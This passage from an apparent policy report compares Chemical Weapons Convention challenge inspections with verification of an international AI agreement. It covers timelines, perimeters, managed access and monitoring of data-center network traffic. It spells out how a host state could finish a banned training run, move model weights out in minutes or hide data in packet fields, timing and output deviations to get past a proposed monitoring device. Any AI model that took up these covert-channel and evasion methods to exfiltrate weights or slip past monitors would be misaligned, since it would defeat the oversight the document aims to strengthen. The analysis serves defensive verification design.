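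If several governments corrected their declarations after a first request, that would suggest they had not taken the threat of inspection seriously before. For now, credible accusations have led to no requests, which looks more like disuse than successful deterrence, at least for the few states that other governments most suspect. Tucker reported in 2002 that some officials and analysts already expected the right to request an inspection to lose all credibility unless a state used it soon.

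### Whether the OPCW could still carry one out

The OPCW has continued to prepare for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors trained in Slovakia with real chemical agents, practising for challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. Member states have done less to prepare. By the end of that month, 51 of the 193 had not named a point of entry, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW also limits most inspectors to seven years of service, although it can now rehire some of them.

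Money has since become a more urgent problem. On 23 November 2026, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget and had used up an €8 million reserve, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, said that by October the United States had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for the year. The unpaid €13.6 million would account for about two thirds of the shortfall.

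Dallafior has asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December while they revise their 2027 plans, TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Planned operations will also stop from 1 January if the arrears don't arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

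The OPCW's shortage of money can't explain why no state requested an inspection in the previous 29 years, but it could affect a request now. The Convention makes no exception for a lack of money, so the Director-General would still have to send a team. Koblentz expects the shortage to prevent new operations, such as an investigation of Russia's use of chemical weapons, and a challenge inspection would need some of the same people and equipment. A small or badly equipped team would be more likely to miss something, which would increase the risk for the accusing state.

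Members can also withhold money deliberately. In December 2023 Russia said it and several partners would keep withholding the part of their dues that paid for the attribution team, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023). An AI inspectorate that relied on yearly payments from the United States and China would be vulnerable to the same tactic. It would also be expensive to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If members paid in advance into a reserve that the inspectorate could spend only on challenge inspections, they would at least be unable to cut off the money once an inspection had begun.

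### Which reasons would apply to AI

An inspection would be more likely to find nothing at the declared commercial cluster. Chemical weapons can leave traces for years. A forensic team found residues of sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi Kurdish village more than four years after it was bombed. A training run leaves mostly data, which the operator can delete. The undeclared military cluster is a better target because the servers themselves would be evidence.

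Retaliation would be easier with AI data centers than with chemical weapons. The United States and China both have many large clusters, so if China demanded an inspection of an American one, the United States could make a similar allegation about a Chinese one within days. Knowing this, each government might decide not to request an inspection of the other.

Under an AI agreement, a suspect's powerful allies would matter less, because the main suspects would be the great powers themselves. The great powers could press smaller countries not to accuse them, and states would fear exposing an informant inside a secret project as much as they did in the chemical cases.

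AI lacks the easier options available for chemical weapons. After a chemical attack, doctors can take blood from the victims without entering the attacker's country. A secret training run has no victims to test, so most of the evidence stays in the suspect's building. This might make governments more willing to demand an inspection, but it might also leave them to choose between doing nothing and using force. In 2018 three governments chose missile strikes over inspections, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit a similar choice about a data center.

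### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that don't depend on one state accusing another. Their work comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, whose database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other under 95 percent of the mechanisms, while in treaties with more members, international bodies carry out the inspections under 47 percent.

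*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data but counts 31 treaties. It finds that international bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. This supports having a neutral inspectorate handle accusations between rivals. But the figures appear to count the mechanisms that treaties provide for, whether or not anyone has used them, so they can't show that such a body would receive any requests.

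Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, along with information that operators volunteer about their machines. An unusual pattern in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They do not specify how unusual the pattern would have to be.

Triggering inspections automatically, whenever a cluster crosses a set threshold, would solve several of the problems that have kept states from using the Convention's procedure. No government would have to make an accusation, reveal a source or fear retaliation for a request. An inspection would also carry less stigma if everyone knew that harmless clusters sometimes trigger one, and a clean result would embarrass nobody. Governments would still argue about where to set the threshold, but they could do it before anyone was under suspicion.

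False alarms would be a serious difficulty. Suppose the network checks 1,000 large data centers every week and wrongly flags 1 percent of them. That would produce 520 unnecessary inspections a year, more than twice the 241 industry inspections that the OPCW plans for 2027. Reducing that number to 20 would require no more than one false alarm in every 2,600 checks. Electricity data alone is unlikely to allow that accuracy, since it can't be used to reliably distinguish heavy customer traffic from training. An operator could also hide a banned run by keeping its chips busy all the time, so that its power use stayed constant.

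The undeclared cluster would be even harder to find. Nobody on the military base would volunteer information about its servers, and a base with its own generators might not show up in the grid data. Export records could show that 1,250 servers were missing, but not where they were. A government with satellite images or an informant would still have to come forward, so an agreement would need to keep the right to accuse as well as the automatic alarm. An alarm also could not force a host to let inspectors in.

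## The timetable, the perimeter and what can leave before access

Once a request stands, the inspected state must let the inspectors in, and Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets a deadline for each step between the accusation and their entry. A state that uses every deadline in full can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days after it learns which site they want to see.

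Declared sites have a shorter timetable because their boundaries are already on record. The table shows the case in which the host gets the minimum 12 hours' notice and then delays for as long as the rules allow.

| Step | Deadline | Undeclared site: hours after notice | Declared site: hours after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team's arrival | 0 | 0 |
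| Team arrives at the point of entry | | 12 | 12 |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 hours after arrival | 24 | 24 |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival | 36 | Usually unnecessary |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival (declared: 24) | 48 | 36 |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site | 120 | Usually unnecessary |
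| Access begins | 108 hours after arrival (declared: 3 hours after the team reaches the perimeter) | 120 | 39 |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after access | 204 | 123 |

The last column applies to chemical weapons stores, weapons plants and some civilian factories. At a declared laboratory or test site for developing chemical weapons, the host has 12 hours instead of three to start giving access, for a total of 48 hours. The 84 hours of inspection don't include briefings, and the inspection can run longer if the host agrees. The team has 72 hours after it gets home to submit a preliminary report. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the final version is due within 30.

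Under these rules, the declared commercial cluster would have to open after 39 hours and the secret military one after 120. The secret site presumably gets three times as long because nobody has agreed on a boundary for it and because a base may hold other secrets the host is entitled to protect. Still, 120 hours is generous for a challenge inspection, since it is also the longest notice the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists for a routine inspection of a chemical plant.

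### Where the perimeter runs

The requesting state draws the first boundary, called the requested perimeter. This perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and can't cut through an existing security fence. If the requesting state wants to include a fenced area, the perimeter must also run at least 10 metres outside that fence. The inspection team redraws any perimeter that breaks these rules. For the example building, which is about 45 metres on each side, the smallest permissible perimeter would be a square about 65 metres on each side.

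A host that objects to the requested perimeter may propose an alternative, but the alternative must contain the whole of the requested one. The host can therefore only make the site larger, which keeps the inspectors farther from the building while the two sides argue. Under the rules, the host should limit the enlargement by meeting at least two of three conditions: the new area is not significantly larger, the new perimeter is a short and uniform distance from the requested one, and part of the requested perimeter is visible from the new one.

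On a military base, the host might propose the outer fence. If the base is two kilometres across, that fence is about eight kilometres long, some 30 times as long as the line around the building. It clearly fails the first two conditions. The team could object that, under the definitions in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, an alternative perimeter "shall conform" to the requirements. The host could reply that, under the requirement itself, the perimeter only "should seek" to meet the conditions. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's proposed perimeter becomes final.

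If the host wins this argument, it must still give the inspectors access to the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, and it must now give them managed access to the rest of the base too. But the host gains room to hide things. During the argument, it could move servers from the cluster to a warehouse elsewhere on the base without the trucks crossing the line that the inspectors are watching. The inspectors could ask to see the warehouse, but they would have 84 hours to search four square kilometres.

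The team can use location-finding equipment and landmarks on a map to check that the host has driven it to the right place. It can start work at once in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. There it may point monitoring instruments inward, wipe surfaces, and take samples of air, soil and waste water.

Samples would be useless at a data center, but instruments might help a little. Scher and colleagues note that power draw, heat and network bandwidth give some clues about what happens inside. From the edge of a 65-metre square, a thermal camera could probably show whether a 10-megawatt cluster was running at heavy load, but not what it was computing. From a fence a kilometre away, it might show very little.

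### Watching the exits

The inspectors also use this band to monitor what leaves. Until they reach the site, the host does the monitoring. Starting 12 hours after the team arrives in the country, the host must record every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter, using traffic logs, photographs or video. It gives this record to the inspectors when they reach the site.

At an undeclared site, this creates three periods before access. For the first 24 hours after notice, nobody has to record anything. For up to another 24 hours, the only record may be the host's. Then, for up to 72 hours, the inspectors can watch the exits but can't go in.

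During that last period the team photographs and logs traffic, and it may inspect departing vehicles under managed access. If the host won't open part of a load, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the allegation. The two sides can agree to add sensors or sample analysis. These measures must not unreasonably delay the site's normal work.

People entering or leaving the site are exempt from inspection, as are incoming vehicles and departing personal passenger cars. The exemption does little to weaken a chemical inspection, because a militarily useful stock of poison weighs tonnes. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on a similar assumption about size. It let inspectors outside a former missile plant weigh departing vehicles, and sometimes x-ray them, if the vehicles were large enough to carry a missile.

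### Time for a banned run

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the example cluster achieves 40 percent of its rated speed, or about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about 70 hours.

At an undeclared site, the host could therefore start a banned run after receiving notice, finish it, and still have 50 hours to clean up. It couldn't do this within the 39 hours that apply to a declared site or the 24 hours in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

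This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues estimate training times by assuming that chips run at half their rated speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Under those assumptions the run takes about 28 hours, which is within the 39-hour deadline and only four hours over the 24-hour one. A larger cluster could meet any of the deadlines. At 40 percent of the 16-bit speed, about 29,000 chips could complete the run in 24 hours, about 18,000 could complete it in 39, and fewer than 6,000 could complete it in 120.

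Few governments would start a banned run on the day they were accused of one, but they might well finish a run already under way. A run that was halfway through when notice arrived would need another 35 hours, so even the declared cluster could complete it before access. If the run ended weeks earlier, which seems more likely, the host could spend the whole period before access getting rid of the evidence.

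### What the host can remove

The chips are the hardest thing to remove. An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the example cluster's 1,250 servers weigh about 160 tonnes. The host would need to disconnect and load 52 servers an hour to empty the building in the 24 hours before anyone has to record vehicles. A determined government might manage it, but the accuser probably has a satellite watching the site, and the trucks would be hard to explain. The empty building would also still have a 10-megawatt power supply and a cooling plant.

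Model weights can leave much faster. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so it takes 320 seconds to cross a link of 25 gigabits a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits a second as typical for a link at the edge of a data center, and at that speed a terabyte takes 80 seconds. A model with a trillion weights at 16-bit precision is two terabytes, so it takes twice as long. The Convention's rules also allow an employee to walk past the inspectors with the model on a small drive in a pocket.

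A host with a secret stock of nerve agent has worse choices. To keep the stock, it has to move it out by truck, and inspectors can search the trucks. If it destroys the stock, it loses the weapon and may still leave traces on the walls and in the soil. The Convention lets a host limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. Even this limited analysis can reveal a clean-up, because the residues can last for years.

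The operator of a cluster can send the finished model to another building, erase the local copy, and start serving customers on the same chips. Erasure can take seconds if the storage is encrypted, because the operator only has to destroy the key. Inspectors who arrive afterward would find chips that retain little or no record of the training job.

### Shorter deadlines

One possible fix is to shorten the timetable. Three days of argument about the perimeter make sense for a sprawling chemical complex, but not for a single building with a wall around it. If an AI agreement dropped those three days and gave undeclared sites the same three-hour briefing as declared ones, inspectors would get in after 12 + 36 + 3 = 51 hours. The 28-hour run could still finish before they entered, but the 70-hour run could not.

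Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter limit of 24 hours from the Executive Council's decision. They also suggest in their draft that declared clusters be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. A team that needed all 12 hours for that leg would have only 12 more to assemble, fly in and clear the border, so the inspectorate would have to station people in or near the countries it was most likely to inspect.

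National procedures also take time. In the United States, a site's owner has four hours to answer a request for consent, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that escorts the inspectors. If the owner refuses, the government may need a warrant, and a 24-hour limit would leave it 20 hours to get one.

Much of the burden of shorter deadlines would fall on honest hosts. A company or a base commander with less time to separate the evidence from unrelated secrets will either expose or cover up more than necessary, and covering up too much makes the inspection less useful. For a declared cluster, the company could prepare most of this in advance, so 24 hours might be reasonable. That deadline would be very hard to meet on a military base that has never expected inspectors.

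No deadline is short enough to stop a five-minute transfer. During the 24 hours, the draft would let officials from a party search people and vehicles leaving the site. This could catch a drive carried out in a pocket, but the search would have to be thorough, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Foreign officials would also be searching engineers or soldiers in their own country. The clause doesn't mention network links.

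### Recording the links

The Convention already requires the host to record vehicles leaving the site, and an AI agreement could require it to record its network traffic from the moment of notice. The simplest version would measure only how much data leaves. This might work on a military base where the cluster normally sends out very little data.

It wouldn't work at the commercial cluster. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip of the H100's generation can produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for customers, and that each token is sent in a wrapper of about 200 bytes. At that rate, 10,000 chips send out 4 gigabytes a second. A stolen terabyte would equal about four minutes of ordinary traffic and add less than 0.06 percent to the total over 120 hours.

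The host could record everything instead. A link running at 100 gigabits a second for 120 hours carries 5.4 million gigabytes, which would fill about 190 hard drives of 28 terabytes. Cankaya and colleagues use a price of €500 a drive, which would put the total just under €100,000. The recording would contain customers' private data, so it would have to stay under seal on the site. The main weakness is that the host would have to switch on the recorder, and could send the weights out before doing so.

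Limiting the speed of the outgoing link would be more reliable. To keep a terabyte from leaving within 120 hours, the agreement would have to cap outgoing traffic at about 18 megabits a second. Sending answers to customers takes up to 32,000 megabits a second, so the cap would effectively shut down a commercial cluster. Since even a weak accusation would probably lead to an inspection under the Convention's voting rule, a government could use the cap to take a competitor offline for days. The cap would be easier to justify at an undeclared site, which has no customers to lose.

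### Keeping the logs

Normally, a cluster's scheduling software records which job ran on which chips and when, and its operators save checkpoints (copies of a partly trained model) in case a run crashes. Part X of the Convention's annex requires the host to tell inspectors which records are available, but doesn't require it to preserve them after notice.

A duty to preserve logs would cost an honest operator little more than storage, but it would do little to restrain a guilty one. A host can delete a log in seconds, and would much rather admit to losing files than face a proven violation.

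The duty would work better if it applied all the time. Suppose the operator of every declared cluster had to keep its scheduling records for two years and send the inspectorate a hash of them each day. A hash is a short number calculated from any amount of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and almost any change produces a different one. The inspectorate could not work out the records from the hashes, but it could tell if the operator had rewritten an old log, because the log would no longer match its hash. The operator could still write a false log in the first place, but it would have to invent a consistent story on the day of the banned run, before it knew what anyone would ask.

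*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are a proposal to add secure devices to AI chips. The devices could check and record what the chips do, which would make logs harder to fake. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if a data center routinely produced verifiable records of most of its activities, inspectors could later use them to check claims about a particular incident. Inspectors would learn nothing from these records about data centers without the devices, including any secret ones.

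### Fingerprinting the traffic in advance

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable today but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Equipment already running when the notice arrives could cover the minutes in which the weights might leave. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to stop chips leaving, if both sides could monitor them. They add that joint monitoring of network traffic might reduce the risk of someone moving weights out.

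Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed a device for the network part. It would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world and give the inspectorate a hash of everything that passes. The design must prevent the operator from using the traffic to smuggle data out and the inspectorate from using the device to spy.

Each data packet has some fields that the sender can fill in freely, such as the port number, and an operator could use them to send a hidden message a few bits at a time. The device first overwrites these fields with random numbers. The operator and the inspectorate generate the numbers together, each committing to its own contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

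The device then calculates the hashes and sends them to the inspectorate over a separate optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Similar splitters let the inspectorate check the parts it doesn't control. Splitters divide a beam of light and contain no processor, so neither side has to trust a chip that the other might have tampered with.

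The operator keeps the full traffic in its own storage. Later, the inspectorate can pick any hash and demand that the operator send the data behind it to a secure verification facility. The facility reruns the customers' requests and checks that they produce the same answers and the same hash, without showing the data to the inspectorate. If the operator had disguised model weights as answers to customers, the check should fail, because no customer's request would produce them.

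The inspectorate can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks would detect the misreporting with 96 percent probability.

The same formula shows how much a precise allegation helps. A terabyte that left the example cluster during the 120 hours after notice would be about 0.058 percent of the traffic in that period. The inspectorate would have an 84 percent chance of catching the transfer if it used all 3,200 checks on those hours, but only about a 2.5 percent chance if it spread them over a year of traffic. These figures assume that the cluster is fully busy and that each record contains about the same amount of data.

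Storage should be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster would have to keep 1.26 billion gigabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They calculate that this is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center, and they consider it a pessimistic upper limit because it assumes no compression and that every token is wrapped separately. A cluster one tenth the size would need a tenth as much storage.

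They also found a way the inspectorate could cheat. If a hash covered only one token, the inspectorate could hash all 200,000 or so tokens that a model uses and find the one that matched. With one specialised chip, it could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Sending at least ten tokens at a time would prevent this, as would calculating each hash over 100 packets.

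### What could still get out

The most serious remaining leak is through the answers. When a facility reruns a request to check an answer, tiny differences in arithmetic can change the result, so the check has to tolerate some deviation. An operator could hide data in those deviations, at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to remove a terabyte in less than three days.

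The example cluster is a twentieth of that size, so it would leak at most 2 megabits a second and need about 46 days to send a terabyte, compared with five minutes without the device. In 120 hours it could still leak about 108 gigabytes, the size of a model with 54 billion weights at 16-bit precision. An operator could also start leaking on the day the run ended, so an accuser who took two months to gather evidence would be too late. Software that gives exactly the same output every time would prevent most of this leakage. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published such software for a leading model in 2026, with supposedly little loss of speed.

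These figures are estimates, because nobody has built the device. A Python simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical link, though other researchers have built packet-cleaning equipment that reaches that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The design also assumes that data has no other way out of the building. Hidden radio transmitters, signals sent through the power lines and drives carried out in pockets would defeat it, so the device would need to be used alongside guards and searches.

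The device makes it hard to take a model out of the building, but it doesn't prevent anyone from training one there. To detect training, the inspectorate would need taps deeper inside the cluster. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe taps that would log random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips, for comparison with what the operator declared. They consider taps on the connections between individual chips very difficult to add. Taps between servers would be easier to add but would reveal less.

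None of this equipment would be in place at the undeclared cluster. By the time inspectors reached the base, the government could have moved the weights and wiped the disks, so the most important evidence would be the 160 tonnes of servers. The most dangerous gap in that site's timetable is therefore the first 24 hours after notice, when nobody has to record vehicles. An AI agreement could require the host to start recording as soon as it receives notice, and let the accuser compare the record with its satellite images. The host would need some video storage and a few guards, and the recording would reveal less about the base than letting the inspectors in three days earlier.

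## Managed access: what the host may cover and what it owes in return

The host must let the inspectors onto the site by the access deadline, but it doesn't have to show them everything. Under managed access, which is set out in Part X of the Convention's verification annex (available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors may see of each place.

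The host has a strong bargaining position. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the inspectors need its agreement for everything they do inside the perimeter. On routine visits they have a general right to interview staff, read records and take samples, but in a challenge inspection they must negotiate each of these. The host can even keep them out of a building. To protect that right, the requested perimeter must run 10 metres outside the walls. If the accusing state could draw the perimeter along the walls, it might be able to force its way indoors.

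Declared chemical sites get less protection. If the state and the OPCW have a facility agreement, inspectors can go wherever it allows without negotiating again. The company in the example could have a similar agreement for its declared cluster, settling in advance which rooms, records and instruments the inspectors may use. The secret military cluster would have no such agreement, so inspectors would have to negotiate all access there.

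The host government, rather than the company, would negotiate with the inspectors. In Britain, two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down usually accompany OPCW inspectors throughout a visit. They help the company protect its commercial secrets and advise it on managed access, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide from UKNA, the British authority that handles inspections. An AI company would need officials who could recognise its secrets.

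### What the host may cover

Part X lists seven measures that a host may take to protect sensitive installations and confidential information "not related to chemical weapons". It may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- shroud displays, stores and equipment, which means covering them so that inspectors can see that something is there but not its details;
- shroud computers and other electronic systems in the same way;
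- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists, or of their breakdown products;
- use random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of things inside a building, to examine;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

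These are examples, and the host can use other measures. According to the US government's analysis, the treaty doesn't define a "sensitive installation", so the host can interpret the term broadly. The host must have a legitimate reason for covering something, but it doesn't have to tell the inspectors that reason.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex restricts what inspectors may take away. They may ask only for information they need, and may not record anything unrelated that they happen to notice. Sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the site. Inspectors may never disclose confidential information, even after they leave the OPCW, and their individual secrecy agreements last for five years after they leave. The US government says the agreements last five years because the information will have lost much of its value by then. The Director-General can punish an inspector who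 leaks confidential information, but the OPCW itself is not liable.

These promises would protect some of an AI company's secrets better than others. No inspector can memorise a terabyte of weights, but an idea that makes training much cheaper might fit in a sentence. An inspector who understood it would be unlikely to forget it before joining a competitor. The idea would probably be out of date after five years, but the company could lose its advantage in the first few months.

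### What the host owes in return

The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional obligations on property and searches. It may protect national security, but it can't use that right, or its constitution, to conceal a breach. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means.

The host must try to show that each covered object or closed room has nothing to do with the allegation. It can lift part of a shroud, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Suppose inspectors at an air base ask about a large object under a tarpaulin that the accuser believes is a tank of nerve agent. The host could lift one corner of the tarpaulin to show a rack of radar electronics. The inspectors would learn roughly what the object was, but very little about how well the radar worked.

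Inspectors must use only the methods they need to settle the allegation, starting with the least intrusive wherever possible. If the host proposes an alternative to full access, the host must also make every reasonable effort to agree with the team on how to establish the facts. Gade, who was the OPCW's chief chemical weapons inspector for nearly a decade, makes this point in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013).

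### A duty to try

The host must make a reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, but it doesn't have to succeed. The US government's analysis explicitly describes this duty as less than an absolute requirement to demonstrate compliance. The Confidentiality Annex sets the same standard, though its wording seems stricter. It lets states protect their secrets "provided that they fulfil their obligations to demonstrate compliance", and those obligations are the ones in Article IX and Part X, which require only a reasonable effort.

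A duty to succeed in resolving the suspicion would be hard on innocent hosts, because a government can't always prove that a room never held a weapon. If failing to prove it were a breach, the host's only safe course would be to give inspectors full access, and its right to protect secrets would be of little use. But because the treaty requires only effort, a host can do everything required of it and still leave the suspicion unresolved. A guilty host can also offer alternatives to full access that it knows to be useless, and inspectors may have trouble distinguishing it from an innocent host that has nothing better to offer.

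An AI agreement might be able to require more, because a cluster's computing capacity is finite and inspectors can calculate it. Suppose the allegation covers the first 15 days of March. The example cluster's chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in that time at their full rated speed, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would use 7.8 percent of the total. If the operator could account for more than 92.2 percent of the chips' time, too little would be left for a banned run. At the chips' faster 8-bit speed, the requirement would rise to about 96 percent. Similar calculations are possible for a chemical plant's raw materials, but ordinary production losses may be large enough to hide the material for a weapon.

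The agreement could therefore set the host a target, such as accounting for 96 percent of chip time by an agreed method. Missing the target shouldn't count as proof of a breach, because an honest operator might have kept poor records. But everyone would know how much evidence was enough, which the Convention's "every reasonable effort" standard leaves open.

### How a list of chemicals became an information barrier

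Of the seven measures, the limit on sample analysis is probably the most useful model for AI. The OPCW analyses samples mainly with a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture into its components, and the spectrometer records a pattern for each component that can be used to identify it.

An analyst who reads all of this data can also identify chemicals that have nothing to do with weapons, such as the ingredients of an unreleased product. According to NIST, the American standards institute, the risk to business secrets was a critical issue for the United States and many other countries as they decided whether to accept the treaty. The commission that prepared for the OPCW's work therefore required instruments that could record relevant chemicals and suppress everything else. A paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *A data analysis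 routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* (1996), describes one unfinished attempt to do this.

The OPCW adopted AMDIS, a program that Steve Stein began developing at NIST in 1995. AMDIS separates the signals of components that leave the chromatograph at nearly the same time. It then compares each component's fingerprint with a library of chemical agents and precursors, and can also check how long the component took to pass through the chromatograph. It reports only the components that match. Mallard, Stein and Toropov explain that NIST designed the program to work without an analyst's input. In an example from Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, two components each match a nerve agent in the library with a score of 97 out of 100. Gregg, then head of the OPCW's laboratory, notes that the program can restrict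 access to all data unrelated to the treaty.

This makes AMDIS an information barrier, a system that takes in secret data and releases only an agreed answer. The idea is common in research on nuclear disarmament, where an inspector needs to know whether a warhead is real and the host wants to keep its design secret. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the barrier as a layer of electronics or software that hides the raw measurements from the inspector and shows only "pass" or "fail".

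### What the barrier hides from inspectors

A barrier can also hide information that inspectors need. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* acknowledges that the restricted mode may prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. The instrument's library, which covered about 5,000 chemicals in 2014, may not include the one a site is making. The Executive Council must approve new entries, so governments control what the instrument can find.

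The treaty's ban also covers many chemicals that aren't on its lists. Chlorine, the gas from the Douma attack, isn't listed, and the Novichok nerve agents weren't added until June 2020, two years after the attack in Britain. An analysis limited to listed chemicals would not have reported either one at the time of those attacks.

When the OPCW investigates an alleged attack, its chemists don't limit themselves to listed chemicals. The *TWG on Chemical Forensics End of Mandate Report* (2026), from an OPCW temporary working group, describes a still broader method that combines chemical analysis with contextual and comparative information. An instrument restricted to listed chemicals is good at establishing whether a drum contains sarin, but much less useful for finding out what happened at a site, which is what inspectors of an AI cluster would need to know.

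False alarms are another problem. Some harmless chemicals produce test results similar to those of listed ones, and Mallard's *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis* examines the risk that inspectors will confuse them. An analyst who can't see the rest of the data has fewer ways to catch such a mistake, which could lead to a false accusation against a government.

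Both sides must also trust the instrument. In Britain, the inspectors' equipment arrives at the airport in sealed bags, and the government's technical adviser checks it against an approved list. Gregg reported in 2014 that several portable instruments had no restricted mode, so a host that insisted on that mode would leave inspectors with a bulky machine that is slow to set up.

Warhead researchers worry more about hidden functions in the electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can yet fully inspect the tiny circuits of a modern digital chip. It describes a barrier built entirely from analog electronics, with no software, that distinguished an object made of depleted uranium from one made of highly enriched uranium. But no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. *Quantifying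 Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

An information barrier is easier to build for chemical inspections than for warheads. Sarin and a secret catalyst are different molecules, so software can report the sarin and hide the catalyst. With a warhead, the measurements that would prove it is real also reveal its design, and an AI cluster poses the same problem.

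### The seven measures in a data center

The Convention's negotiators could let hosts cover computers and log them off because computers are incidental to a chemical inspection. A plant's computers may control the pumps and hold business secrets, but inspectors are looking for toxic chemicals, which are in the pipes. In a data center, inspectors would need to find out what the computers did.

Letting the host remove papers would do little harm, because inspectors don't need secrets such as a sketch of a model's architecture. They do need the scheduling records, so an AI agreement would have to prohibit the host from removing those.

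Shrouding would work well for questions about hardware. If the government says the secret building on its base contains only radar computers, it could cover the racks, let the inspectors choose a few, and uncover those just enough to show their processors. Wasil and colleagues see a precedent in a nuclear arms treaty that allows a limited number of structured inspections, in which inspectors count, for example, the reentry vehicles on a missile.

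A military host may still object to having inspectors so close to its secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that states accepted this risk in nuclear inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, which would leave a host with less to cover.

Shrouding the equipment at the declared cluster would do little to resolve the dispute. It could let inspectors count the servers without seeing how the company connects its chips, but nobody disputes the count. Opening the servers wouldn't help either, because a chip looks the same whatever it has computed.

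Logging off computers could destroy evidence. Turning off a screen is harmless, but if the host also ends the job running on the chips, their working memory soon loses its contents. An AI agreement should let the host turn off its screens but forbid it from wiping memory or storage without first making a sealed copy.

That memory also holds the secret, the model's weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model fits in the memory of 25 chips, and a cluster of 10,000 might hold hundreds of copies while it serves customers. The best evidence of a banned run still in progress would be weights in memory that changed from one step to the next. An inspector who could read the memory closely enough to see this could also copy the model, but if the host covered the memory completely to protect the model, it would hide the violation too.

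Random selective access transfers better than the other measures. The example cluster is a single building, so inspectors would choose among chips and hours instead of among buildings. The 70-hour banned run would take 700,000 chip-hours, and it would take the same number if the operator used fewer chips for longer. The first 15 days of March contain 3.6 million chip-hours, so the run would fill about 19 percent of them. If the inspectors picked ten chip-hours at random, they would have an 88 percent chance of hitting the run. With twenty, they would have an almost 99 percent chance.

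The inspectors could therefore leave nearly all of the cluster's work unseen. If the run had been more efficient, it would have used fewer chip-hours, and they would need more picks. Each pick would also have to lead to a record they could trust, and the host must not know the picks in advance.

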